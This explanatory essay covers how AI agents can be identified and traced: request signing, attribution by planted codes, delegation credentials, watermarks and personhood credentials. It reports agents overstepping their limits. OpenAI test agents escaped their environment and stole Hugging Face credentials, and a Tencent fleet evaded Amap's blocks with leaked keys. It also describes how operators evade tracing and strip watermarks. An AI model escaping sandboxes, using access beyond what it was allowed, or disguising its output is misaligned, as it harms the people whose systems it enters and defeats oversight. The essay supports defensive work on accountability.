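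This is a good reply to the fear that a newcomer would need a gatekeeper's permission to prove its identity, but a weaker one to the fear that nobody would let the newcomer in. A shop that has checked the signature may still not recognise the address, and a busy shopkeeper will probably rely on whatever list the shop's security company provides. Singh estimates that such lists can handle tens of well-known agents but not hundreds of thousands of independent operators. Nottingham himself told the November meeting that reputations building up over time could lead to centralisation.

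Many small operators don't have a stable website where they can publish a key. Singh, who develops software for this purpose, proposes shared directories that would publish many operators' public keys, while each operator kept its own secret key. That would make signing easier, but the companies running the directories would be another set of intermediaries, and websites could still refuse unfamiliar agents.

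The working group has acknowledged the danger. An early version of its charter, *DRAFT Charter*, ruled out new "choke points" around bot identity. Under the milder approved charter, the group is to take care to avoid bottlenecks and to address the effects on the web's openness.

A rival proposal tries to avoid identifying operators. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system meant to let websites admit wanted bots and limit how many requests they make, without tying each request to a particular sender. The working group gave it 40 minutes on the agenda for a July meeting, as much time as the signature draft (IETF, 2026). Anonymous authentication might be enough for a site that only wants to avoid being overwhelmed, but a shop with a disputed order needs to know which company to contact.

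## Can an agent be traced to the person behind it?

If a harmful agent doesn't sign its requests, the victim has to use what it did to work out who was running it. This can be difficult even when everyone involved keeps good records and wants to find the answer, as two AI companies discovered in July 2026.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers. The company used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder did and which credentials it touched. But the *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the model behind the attack as unknown. It could have been a model hosted by an AI company or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

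The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills. They had escaped from the test environment to look for the answers. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after discovering the theft. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the source.

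The companies made the connection partly because the agents had left stolen credentials behind. It also helped that OpenAI both operated the agents and provided their models. If a customer had been running them, OpenAI would have had to find the right account among all the others.

### Marked text

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty of tracing an agent to the person behind it the attribution gap. The victim sees what the agent does but not the account behind it, while the model's provider sees the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues don't think agents are inherently more anonymous than people. Investigators can put the evidence together by hand, as they do with human attackers, but agents may cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

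Chocron and colleagues propose a quicker way to connect the two sets of records. Suppose a badly configured agent is overwhelming the shoe shop's server with price checks. The procedure would be:

1. The shop reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, whose requests model providers have agreed to handle.
2. The authority puts a distinctive code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, into a page the agent is about to read, and records when the agent reads it.
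3. The authority sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches the text that its models received in that window. A match identifies the session and the customer account.
5. The provider can warn the customer or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authority for a legal investigation.

The authority never sees other customers' sessions, and the provider doesn't tell the operator about the search. Operators don't have to register in advance or identify themselves to every site. Police trace ransom money in a similar way, by recording the serial numbers of the banknotes and waiting for them to turn up.

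The authority may not need to plant a code. Any passage the agent has read can identify its session if the passage is long and unusual enough to appear in only that one. The victim of a scam, for example, could supply a message he had sent to the scammer. But the provider must still have the logs. If the authority does need to plant something, it has to guess where the agent will go next.

Hugging Face could have planted codes in the files the intruder was copying. To find the codes, OpenAI would then have had to search the records of its internal tests as well as those of its customers.

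### Operators who don't want to be found

In Chocron and colleagues' tests, a simple search found every code that reached the model. Some codes did not reach it, because web agents often strip or summarise a page before the model reads it. A dishonest operator can deliberately keep codes from the model by having another program reword everything the agent reads.

The authority can instead plant properties that should survive rewording, such as an angry tone, a particular topic or a conversational habit. Many callers are angry, so one property is weak evidence. The authority secretly chooses several from a long list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them. The list for conversations had 30 properties, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five.

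The table shows how often the search found marked sessions when the authority planted five properties. In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the whole list and tries to replace every property on it.

| Setting | Matches required | No evasion | Rewording | Targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
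| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting worked best in conversations, which is where scammers operate. Planting nine properties brought the success rate back up to 84.7%. The rewriting also damaged the messages, removing 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers and making the text about twice as long. An operator could instead abandon every conversation that might be marked, but at one setting this meant also abandoning 84% of ordinary conversations.

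False matches could be a serious problem for a large provider. If 10,000 other conversations were under way in the time window, a 1.5% error rate would produce 150 false matches alongside the right one. Requiring six matches out of nine would cut the false matches to about 20, but the search would then miss about a fifth of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues intend the results as a shortlist for the provider's staff to review. Suspending everyone on the list would mostly punish innocent customers.

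These were also laboratory tests, in which an AI model wrote the conversations and no provider searched its real logs. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

Even a correct match leads only to an account. Somebody may have opened it with a stolen card, or it may belong to a start-up with thousands of users, which would then have to search its own records.

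### Registration numbers for AI

Agents would be easier to trace if they carried identification from the start. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed this in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They compared AI systems with aircraft, since investigators can identify a particular Boeing 747 and also look up information about 747s in general. They suggested that each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, could have an identifier linked to information about it. A user could check its safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to question after an accident. They thought IDs were most worthwhile for systems that could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

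Signed requests and agent cards now provide some of this information about operators, but the shop still needs a separate record of the delegation.

### What the user signs

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, make delegation one of four parts of an agent's identity, alongside its keys and records of its model and behaviour. Their aim is to tie each agent to a responsible human through a permission that has limits and an end date. For the woman buying running shoes, a delegation credential might look like this:

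```
From:    the woman's public key
To:      the agent's public key
Task:    buy one pair of running shoes
Limit:   £90
Valid:   1 June, 12:00 to 18:00
Status:  address of a list of withdrawn credentials
Signed:  signature made with the woman's secret key
```

The agent sends this credential with the order and signs the order with its own secret key, so a thief who copied only the credential could not use it. The shop checks both signatures, then compares the order with the limit and the time. If the agent tries to spend £140, the shop can see that the woman did not allow it.

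She can't take back a file the agent has already received, so she withdraws permission early by adding the credential to the public list. In the systems Ramil and colleagues build on, a shared registry holds such lists, usually on a blockchain, a database no single company controls. A shop that doesn't check the list, or relies on an old copy, will still accept the credential. Expiry is more dependable because the shop only needs a clock to check it. A permission that lasts six hours is therefore safer than one that lasts a year, even if the user can withdraw both.

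Some limits are harder to enforce. If the agent buys an £80 pair from each of two shops, both orders look valid unless the shops share a record or a payment company tracks the total. A shop can check that the product is a pair of running shoes, but not whether she would like them. And if hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into buying the wrong pair, the credential will still be valid, although its spending limit will keep the loss to £90.

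The public key at the top also doesn't show who the woman is. A bank, a government or somebody else the shop trusts has to confirm that the key belongs to her. Otherwise a fraudster can generate a new pair of keys and use them to authorise his own agent.

### How many agents did it?

Giving every agent an identifier assumes that people can tell where one agent ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets Claude improve his home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and calls in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no one recognises the one that approved the change. The eighteen Claudes might count as one agent, because they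 started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and a responsible human "thin identity". They think the law will also need "thick identity", a way to tell AI agents apart as lasting units with consistent goals, because people can't supervise everything their agents do. In their view, the law could deter an agent by taking away resources it needs for its goals, but only if the penalty falls on the right agent.

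Their solution is a new kind of company called an A-corp, owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would act through a secure digital certificate, and the law would not treat anything done without the certificate as the company's act. The AI in charge could give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to buy supplies but not to borrow money.

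A court could then look at whose certificate the copies used and make that company pay, without deciding how many copies had worked on a contract. The company's human owners might also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs running an A-corp to guard its certificate, since they could lose the money and computing power they need if they shared it with an AI that had different goals. Badly run A-corps would eventually run out of both. This is a prediction about how future AIs will respond to incentives, and nobody has yet tested it on working A-corps.

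The certificate would be most useful for contracts and payments, because the other party can refuse to deal without it. It would be much less useful for the crime in Arbel and colleagues' own story, because an agent that breaks into a network has no reason to present a certificate and the network's owner has no chance to ask for one. OpenAI's agents would not have shown one to Hugging Face. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and consider legal mandates. If the law required companies that rent out computing power to demand a certificate, investigators would have a lead even when the agent signed nothing. But a fraudster might still pay someone to pose as the owner, as happens with ordinary companies.

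### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

A large number of AI agents may belong to far fewer people. The security firm Wiz traced about 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to some 17,000 people. If Moltbook had held a vote with one ballot per agent, the average owner would have had about 88 votes.

Free identities are also poor protection against fraud. Suppose an agent can cheat a shop out of £30, and the worst the shop can do is ban it. If a new identity costs nothing, the operator can register another agent and do it again. Cheating stops paying if the operator loses a £100 deposit each time, or a reputation worth more than £30. Ramil and colleagues include a version of this deposit in their scheme by tying collateral to an agent's actions. But a deposit large enough to deter a fraudster may also deter a student who wants to try out an agent.

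Tying every agent to a verified person would let a shop ban all 88 at once. The shop would not need to know the person's name, only that the same person was behind them.

### Agents without a cooperative provider

Chocron and colleagues' protocol needs a provider that keeps logs and agrees to search them. It can cover an open-weight model that a company hosts for customers, but not an agent whose operator runs the model on its own machines. Operators can have good reasons to run a model themselves. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. A criminal can run a model the same way and keep the agent's records private.

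Outsiders can still look for clues agents leave. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a search that began after Reuters reported that agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a wiki to swap test answers. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases those agents had used. Swarmchasers, the online group he belongs to, said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. This method works on agents that aren't disguised, but an operator who knows about the search can easily change the names.

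The group next found a fleet of agents running on Tencent's cloud service in China. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) report that between 28 September and 8 October the agents made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, a mapping service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. They were trying to answer everyday questions, such as which zoo entrance most visitors used. When Amap blocked them, they tried to get around its defences, in some cases with access keys that other people had accidentally published.

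The researchers traced the agents' code to a Tencent Cloud sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs. They also questioned the agents while the fleet was active, using text on their website, hidden from human readers, that offered to look up data for agents that asked. When they asked one agent which model it was, it replied only that it was an automated research agent. When they asked about its environment, it said it was in a Tencent sandbox but refused to give further details for security reasons.

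An agent's account of its own identity is weak evidence. Some agents in the fleet called themselves Claude, which Eicher and colleagues think was probably a mistake. The sandbox was a better clue because the researchers could compare the agent's answer with other technical traces.

On 16 October, two days after the full report appeared, Tencent acknowledged the agents. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), the company said it had been using them to evaluate other developers' models, and that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible. Outsiders had therefore found the right company without access to any provider's logs, but they did not establish which models were involved or who at Tencent had started the agents.

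An agent on a criminal's own computer would be harder to trace, because it would not run on a large company's infrastructure and no company could confirm the result. The police would have to follow its internet connection, accounts and any money it received, as they would if the criminal had done everything by hand. That might be enough to catch him, but they would have to repeat the investigation for every such operator.

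## Can marks in AI output show that an agent made it?

An AI agent that doesn't sign its requests may still leave evidence in what it writes. AI companies can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in their models' text and attach signed records to the pictures their models make. Such a mark can show that a particular company's model was probably used to produce a message, but not whether an agent sent the message or a person pasted it in from a chatbot. Anyone who wants to deceive the recipient also has a reason to remove the mark.

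### Green words and red words

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software is more likely to pick a token with a high score. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed a way to leave a trace in these picks:

1. The software combines a secret key with the token it has just written, and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list contains a fixed share *g* of the tokens.
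2. It adds a bonus to the score of every green token, then picks the next token at random as usual.
3. It draws up new lists for the following token, so a word can be green in one place and red in another.

Suppose an agent is about to tell a seller that it will pay "soon" or "shortly". If "shortly" is green and "soon" is red, the agent becomes a little more likely to write "shortly". A larger bonus for green words makes the mark easier to find but the writing worse, according to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024).

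A detector that has the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. People who don't know the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. For a text of *T* tokens, the detector computes

*z* = (green count − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)).

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies in unmarked text.

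Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the green share of the text to 65%. A passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would have 130 green tokens instead of the expected 100, which gives *z* = 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high by chance. A message of 20 tokens would have 13 green tokens instead of 10, which gives *z* = 1.3. A detector that flagged this message would also flag about one in eight human-written messages of that length.

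With these numbers, *z* is 0.3√*T*, so a text has to be four times as long to double the score. A platform with the key could raise the score by pooling an account's messages, but someone who has received a single message about a second-hand sofa can't. Twenty messages of 20 tokens each would together give *z* = 6, if the same model wrote all of them.

Some text has little room for a mark, however long it is. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that sums, facts and much computer code leave the model almost no choice of words. The same must be true of the addresses, prices and order numbers that a shopping agent sends.

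### The watermarks in Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT

Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models and has released the code (InfoQ, 2026). SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament between them, rather than favouring a green list. The secret key and the preceding few tokens determine which candidate wins each round. Over many different contexts, each word still comes up about as often as it would without the watermark, so the writing shouldn't suffer. When Google tried this on part of Gemini's traffic, users' ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

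Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company applies the mark worldwide, including when customers use Claude through another company's cloud service. The list of marked models now includes many that Anthropic released before August. The mark contains no information about the user.

OpenAI chose a narrower approach, described by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. In October it announced that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union with its own method, textGrain. Customers who build products on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. An operator that wants its agent to pass as human can therefore leave it off, which is a large gap for anyone hoping to recognise agents.

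OpenAI tested textGrain with a detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked text. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse for mathematical text. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

We would expect a fall roughly this steep if the software uses the previous four tokens to decide which tokens to favour next. A token then counts as evidence only if it and the four before it all survive. If each has a 75% chance of surviving, all five survive only 24% of the time, and *z* in the 200-token example would fall from 4.2 to about 1. OpenAI's method differs in its details, but it also depends on the preceding text.

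Other tests look more encouraging. *ByteMark* (2026) reports that after software deleted 15% of the words at random, detectors for SynthID-Text and the green-list scheme would still score a marked text above a human one in more than 95% of pairs. But in practice a detector needs a threshold for flagging text, and a marked text can score higher than most human writing yet still fall below that threshold.

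textGrain also leaves part of each choice to ordinary chance, so that the same question doesn't always produce the same answer. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that editing hides it more easily than some earlier watermarks when the text is predictable. They blame the way OpenAI built it, since they found another scheme that leaves as much to chance and can still be detected.

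Their result concerns long texts. Suppose a text has *n* tokens, about *n*<sup>−*p*</sup> of them still carry the mark after editing, as a share of the total, and the model has about an *n*<sup>−*q*</sup> chance of picking a word other than the most likely one. The basic form of textGrain is detectable if *p* + *q* < 1/2, while the earlier schemes need only 2*p* + *q* < 1. For example, if the model picks a word other than the most likely one 2.5% of the time in a text of 10,000 tokens, then *q* = 0.4. About 40% of the tokens would have to keep OpenAI's mark for it to be detectable, compared with 6% for the earlier schemes. These percentages are rough, because the theorem describes how the limits change with length and ignores constant factors.

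### Who can check for a watermark?

The shoe shop can't run any of these tests, because it doesn't have the keys. OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of false positives and false negatives. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, and for some companies that have to check their own output.

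Companies have good reason to be cautious about releasing watermark keys and detectors, because a published key would let anyone forge the mark and a public detector would let people test whether they had disguised it. For now, text watermarks are like the secret banknote features that only a central bank's laboratory can check. Outsiders have no equivalent of the hologram, which any shop can check.

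Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether a company marks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (September 2026) tried to find the watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 without the key. He repeatedly had the model write different strings of digits and then choose one of four fruits, since a watermark should shift the model's choices when the digits change. Ten versions of an established test found no watermark, although Anthropic states that the model is marked.

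A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable, and none in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often after some strings than others, which broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked model from another company also showed a shift of the same size. After Anthropic marked the other two Claude models, one of them showed a similar shift and refused no requests. This is decent evidence that the test had detected the watermark, though a regulator would probably want the watermark's key.

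Another option is to judge a text by its style. Detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram look for features common in AI writing, including certain words and sentence patterns. They don't need a company's key, and they can examine text that has no watermark. The best commercial ones now make few mistakes, even on passages of under 50 words.

This is still inspection, so its accuracy depends on who is writing and how hard the imitator tries. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that several early detectors were biased against non-native English writers. A watermark detector should not have this bias, because people who don't know the key have no way to favour the key's words, however they write. The detector's designers can therefore use probability to calculate its false-positive rate.

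### Can an agent's clicks carry a mark?

The agent that buys running shoes might not write any sentences. *AgentMark* (2026) gives the example of a model whose output says that Alice bookmarked a post with a travel tag. The website receives only the bookmark and the tag, not the words that carried the watermark.

Several groups have tried to mark the actions themselves. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the agent's model gives a probability to every link or button it could press next, and a secret key then influences which one it picks. If three pairs of shoes are equally suitable, the key could determine which pair the agent looks at first. A long visit might contain dozens of such choices, but a payment page with only one sensible button gives the key nothing to influence. Searches the agent types also carry no mark, because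 the system writes them without using the key.

To find the mark, the checker needs the secret key and the operator's log of the probabilities at every step. An operator could use the mark to show, after a dispute, that a visit was or wasn't its agent's, but the shop could not use it to discover an undeclared agent. An operator willing to keep such logs and share its key could also sign its requests, which would be much more useful to the shop.

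Watermarks that depend on exact step numbers fail when the record of a visit has gaps. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) puts the signal into the way one action follows another, so that a checker can find it in part of a visit. *AgentMark* marks the agent's planning decisions. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) has a different purpose. It adds extra actions to training data so that the owner can later tell whether someone else trained an agent on it.

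### A photograph of damaged shoes

Agents can also send pictures. Suppose a fraudster's agent asks the shop for a refund and attaches an AI-generated photograph of a split sole. The file might contain two kinds of mark.

One kind of mark is provenance metadata, a record attached to the file that can list the tool that made the picture, when it was made, and any later edits. The company signs the record, so the shop can detect any change to it. Most large companies use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

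The other method is a watermark in the picture itself. Google's SynthID changes an image in ways people can't see but a detector can. OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would use both methods for images from ChatGPT, Codex and its service for developers. It has since added SynthID to audio. According to Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026), Google lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as partners too. Meta combines C2PA records with its own image watermark.

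Sharing a picture often separates it from its record. OpenAI warns that uploads, downloads, resizing and screenshots can all do this. A SynthID mark is more likely to survive because it is part of the image, but it carries less information, and cropping or compression can degrade it. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how often the record or the mark survives.

The shop can upload the photograph to OpenAI's public checking tool. If the tool finds a mark, the shop has good grounds to refuse the refund. If it finds none, the picture could be a real photograph, an AI image whose marks were removed by a messaging app, or an image from another company's model. OpenAI tells users that an image with no mark may still have come from its tools.

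Camera makers and news organisations also use C2PA, and there the incentives are reversed. A photographer who wants a newspaper to believe a picture will keep the record because it helps show that the picture is genuine. The shop could in theory require a signed camera record with every refund request, so that a missing record would count against the customer. But it would then also turn away honest customers whose phones don't create these records. By early 2026 C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates, but The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* describes adoption as uneven.

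### The argument that no watermark can last

Better engineering may not solve the problem of removal. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark "strong" if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the output noticeably worse. A "weak" one survives only a specified range of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge whether one answer to a question is as good as another.
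- The attacker can make small random changes that often leave the answer just as good, and a long series of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

The proof assumes that a detector seldom flags unmarked work, because it must avoid false accusations. Most of the possible good answers to a question must therefore count as unmarked. An attacker who keeps making random changes, and rejects any that lower the quality, gradually moves away from the original answer. After enough changes, the attacker is very likely to have reached an unmarked answer, almost regardless of the starting point. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, or even which kind of watermark the company used.

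Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three text watermarks. For the green-list scheme, the average *z* fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low to distinguish the text from human writing with any confidence. GPT-4 compared the versions and rated the originals only slightly better.

The theorem covers attacks that remove a watermark while preserving an answer's quality, but not necessarily its meaning. Such an attack may therefore be less useful to a fraudster, whose message has to name a particular bank account, than to a cheating student, who may be happy with any essay that earns the same grade. But the more exactly a message has to be worded, the less room it has for a watermark, and Zhang and colleagues point out that when a question has only one good answer, that answer can't carry a watermark at all.

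Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, but says it is debatable whether the rewritten text is still AI-generated. That argument may be fair when a person does the rewriting, but it doesn't apply when another program does, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Zhang and colleagues themselves argue that weak watermarks are still useful. Such watermarks identify text that people copy without changing it, help AI companies keep their own output out of new training data, and make cheating somewhat harder. Most people who paste in a chatbot's answer probably don't try to hide it. Copiers that block the copying of banknotes similarly stop casual forgers. But the operator of a deceptive agent can automate the disguise once and apply it to every message. InfoQ reports that within hours, open-source developers responded to the new watermarks with tools to counter them.

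Zhang and colleagues predicted in 2023 that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved. Models have improved greatly since then, and many can now easily judge the quality of a short message.

### False accusations

Watermarks can also point to the wrong author. Like any detector, a watermark detector will flag some human text by chance. Somebody might also forge a mark to make a true report look machine-made, or to make an AI company appear responsible for a libel. A study published by the European Commission (2026) therefore judges a mark's reliability partly by how hard it is to learn and forge. Desyatirikov notes that researchers have already studied ways to "steal" watermarks. Zhang and colleagues mention a scheme that hides a digital signature in the text. Anyone could check the signature, and it would be much harder to forge, but their impossibility result also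 covers publicly checkable marks, so a deceiver could still remove it.

A watermark can mislead even when nobody forges it. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the translation carries its watermark. If a Polish seller writes an advertisement for his sofa and asks Claude to translate it into English, a detector may report AI text even though the seller is a person and his offer is genuine. Light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect. Anthropic says its watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, so a dating site that banned everyone with marked messages would lose many people who only wanted help with their English.

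### Models that never add a mark

A deceiver can avoid adding a watermark in the first place instead of removing it later. The software that picks each token normally adds the watermark, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls that software, so they can leave the watermark out. The operator of an agent built on OpenAI's models can also leave watermarking switched off.

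*OpenStamp* (2026) describes an attempt to build the watermark into the model, so that its output would carry the mark whichever software ran it. On two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the detector found nearly all the marked text while wrongly flagging one unmarked passage in a thousand.

Even if this worked on every new model, people could keep using the old ones. Britain withdrew its old £1 coin, but no government can do the same with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Unmarked text also doesn't show when it was generated.

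### Europe's marking rules

The European Union still requires marking. Under Article 50(2) of its AI Act, providers of generative AI systems must mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and a grace period for older ones ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The duty applies only to content, so an agent that only clicks and buys produces nothing to mark.

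The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how companies can comply with the Act. The European Commission says that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act, and that signatories can rely on its measures to show that they comply, while other companies have to persuade the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final version, sets out the main technical commitments:

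- **Layers.** Providers use at least two kinds of mark where one can't meet all four requirements alone. An image might have both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so one layer is enough.
- **Length.** Providers watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens. Shorter text is exempt.
- **Detectors.** Providers offer a free way to check for their marks. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if checking is expensive, but regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers always have free access.
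- **Shared detection.** By 2 February 2027, providers have to make their watermark detectors work together.

The 200-token threshold makes sense because watermarks are harder to detect in short texts, but it exempts most messages on dating sites and marketplaces. Anthropic says it watermarks all text from its supported models, so a platform with access to the detector might still find evidence of Claude's use by pooling short messages.

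Someone who suspects that AI wrote a text may have to try one company's detector after another. Shared detection would remove this obstacle. The code allows several solutions, including a common service that passes each query to the right detector, a public sign in the content showing which detector to use, and a single detector run by a group of companies. These would help the shoe shop only if the companies also let shops use them, and so far detectors described as "free" have not been open to everybody.

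By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that have not signed still have to obey Article 50(2) if they provide generative AI systems in the EU. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's absence is notable because both release popular open-weight models, which other people can run without a watermark.

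### Why people leave the dye in diesel

Governments have long required marks on imitations and on cheaper versions of taxed goods, and some of these marks work quite well. In the United States, the Hobby Protection Act of 1973 requires anyone who makes or imports imitation collectors' coins to mark them "COPY", plainly and permanently. Federal rules require the letters to be sunk into the surface. In 2014 Congress extended the law to people who sell unmarked imitations.

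Most makers of souvenir coins have little reason to leave off the word "COPY". Their customers want a cheap replica and don't mind the word, and regulators can find the company at its address. Removing the sunken letters later would damage the surface, which a coin dealer would examine closely. But a counterfeiter who wants to sell a fake as a rare silver dollar won't stamp "COPY" on it, so a coin without the word may still be a fake.

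Fuel dye has to work against people with a stronger motive. Many countries tax diesel for tractors less than diesel for road vehicles, or not at all, and colour the cheaper fuel so inspectors can recognise it in a lorry's tank. Under American federal law, a driver who uses dyed fuel on the road risks a penalty of $1,000 or $10 a gallon, whichever is larger. Someone who puts 100 gallons in the tank avoids $24.40 in federal tax. Leaving aside state taxes, doing this loses money on average if inspectors catch more than about one such tank in 41.

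The driver could buy fuel with the dye removed, and criminals in Ireland sold a lot of it. But they needed a plant, tankers and somewhere to dump the waste, all of which police could find. In 2015 Britain and Ireland added a new marker that was much harder to remove.

Farmers leave the dye in because it costs them nothing and the fuel is cheap. Most lorry drivers leave it in because removal is expensive and an inspector might stop them. Honest AI users, like the farmers, have little reason to remove a watermark, since they can't see it and it doesn't spoil their text. Businesses may even want it to show that they comply with the law. A dishonest operator has much less to deter them than the driver does, because software can reword a message for almost nothing and leaves no physical evidence like a tanker. Article 50(2) also puts the duty to mark on the company that provides the AI system,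 and the recipient usually has no way to check for a watermark.

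## Would it work better to certify people instead?

A dishonest operator gains by removing a watermark, so it may make more sense to mark the genuine article, which here is the human. A dating site, for example, would ask visitors for a credential that only people can get, instead of trying to work out which of them are software. An operator who wanted to pass an agent off as human would then have to forge a credential or get hold of a real one.

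*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work. A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person, without showing which person. A government, company or charity could issue it. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can use the credential to connect the accounts, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

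The proposal relied on the fact that AI in 2024 could not pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. The second limit will last only if issuers replace their cryptographic methods when someone finds a weakness.

### One login, step by step

Suppose the woman who bought the running shoes wants to join a dating site. She first needs a credential. Her phone makes a secret key and a matching public key, and an issuer checks that she is a real person who has not had a credential before. The issuer then lets her add her public key to its list of valid keys. It can record her passport number as used without recording which key she added.

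When she signs up to the site:

1. The site asks for proof that she is a person who has no account there.
2. Her phone puts her secret key and the site's name through a formula that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The result is a long number called a nullifier, which is always the same for her at this site and different at every other site.
3. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that she holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the issuer's list, and that the nullifier came from that key. (It is a bit like proving that you can open one of the lockers in a station without showing which.)
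4. The site checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its records. If the number is new, the site saves it and opens her account.

If she tries to open a second account, the site sees the same number and can refuse. If the site bans her, she can't use that credential to come back under another name. The shoe shop would see a different number, so the two businesses couldn't match her accounts by comparing nullifiers. The issuer takes no part in the login and doesn't learn that it happened.

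### How does an issuer know that someone is new?

The cheapest method is to rely on documents that governments already limit to one per person. But a photograph of a document is weak evidence of identity. NASCUS's *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap ‘Full Identity Packs’ Undermine Biometric Security* (2026) describes criminals who buy scans of real identity documents in bulk, each with a matching selfie, and use software that imitates a camera to get through live video checks. A credential issued to one of these buyers would be genuine, like the banknotes Waterlow printed for Alves Reis. Chips in modern passports are harder to fake because they hold data the government has digitally signed.

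An issuer can also ask people it already trusts to vouch for newcomers. This can be good evidence that someone exists, but it is weaker evidence that they don't already have a credential. A man whose colleagues have never met his football team could get one credential through each group.

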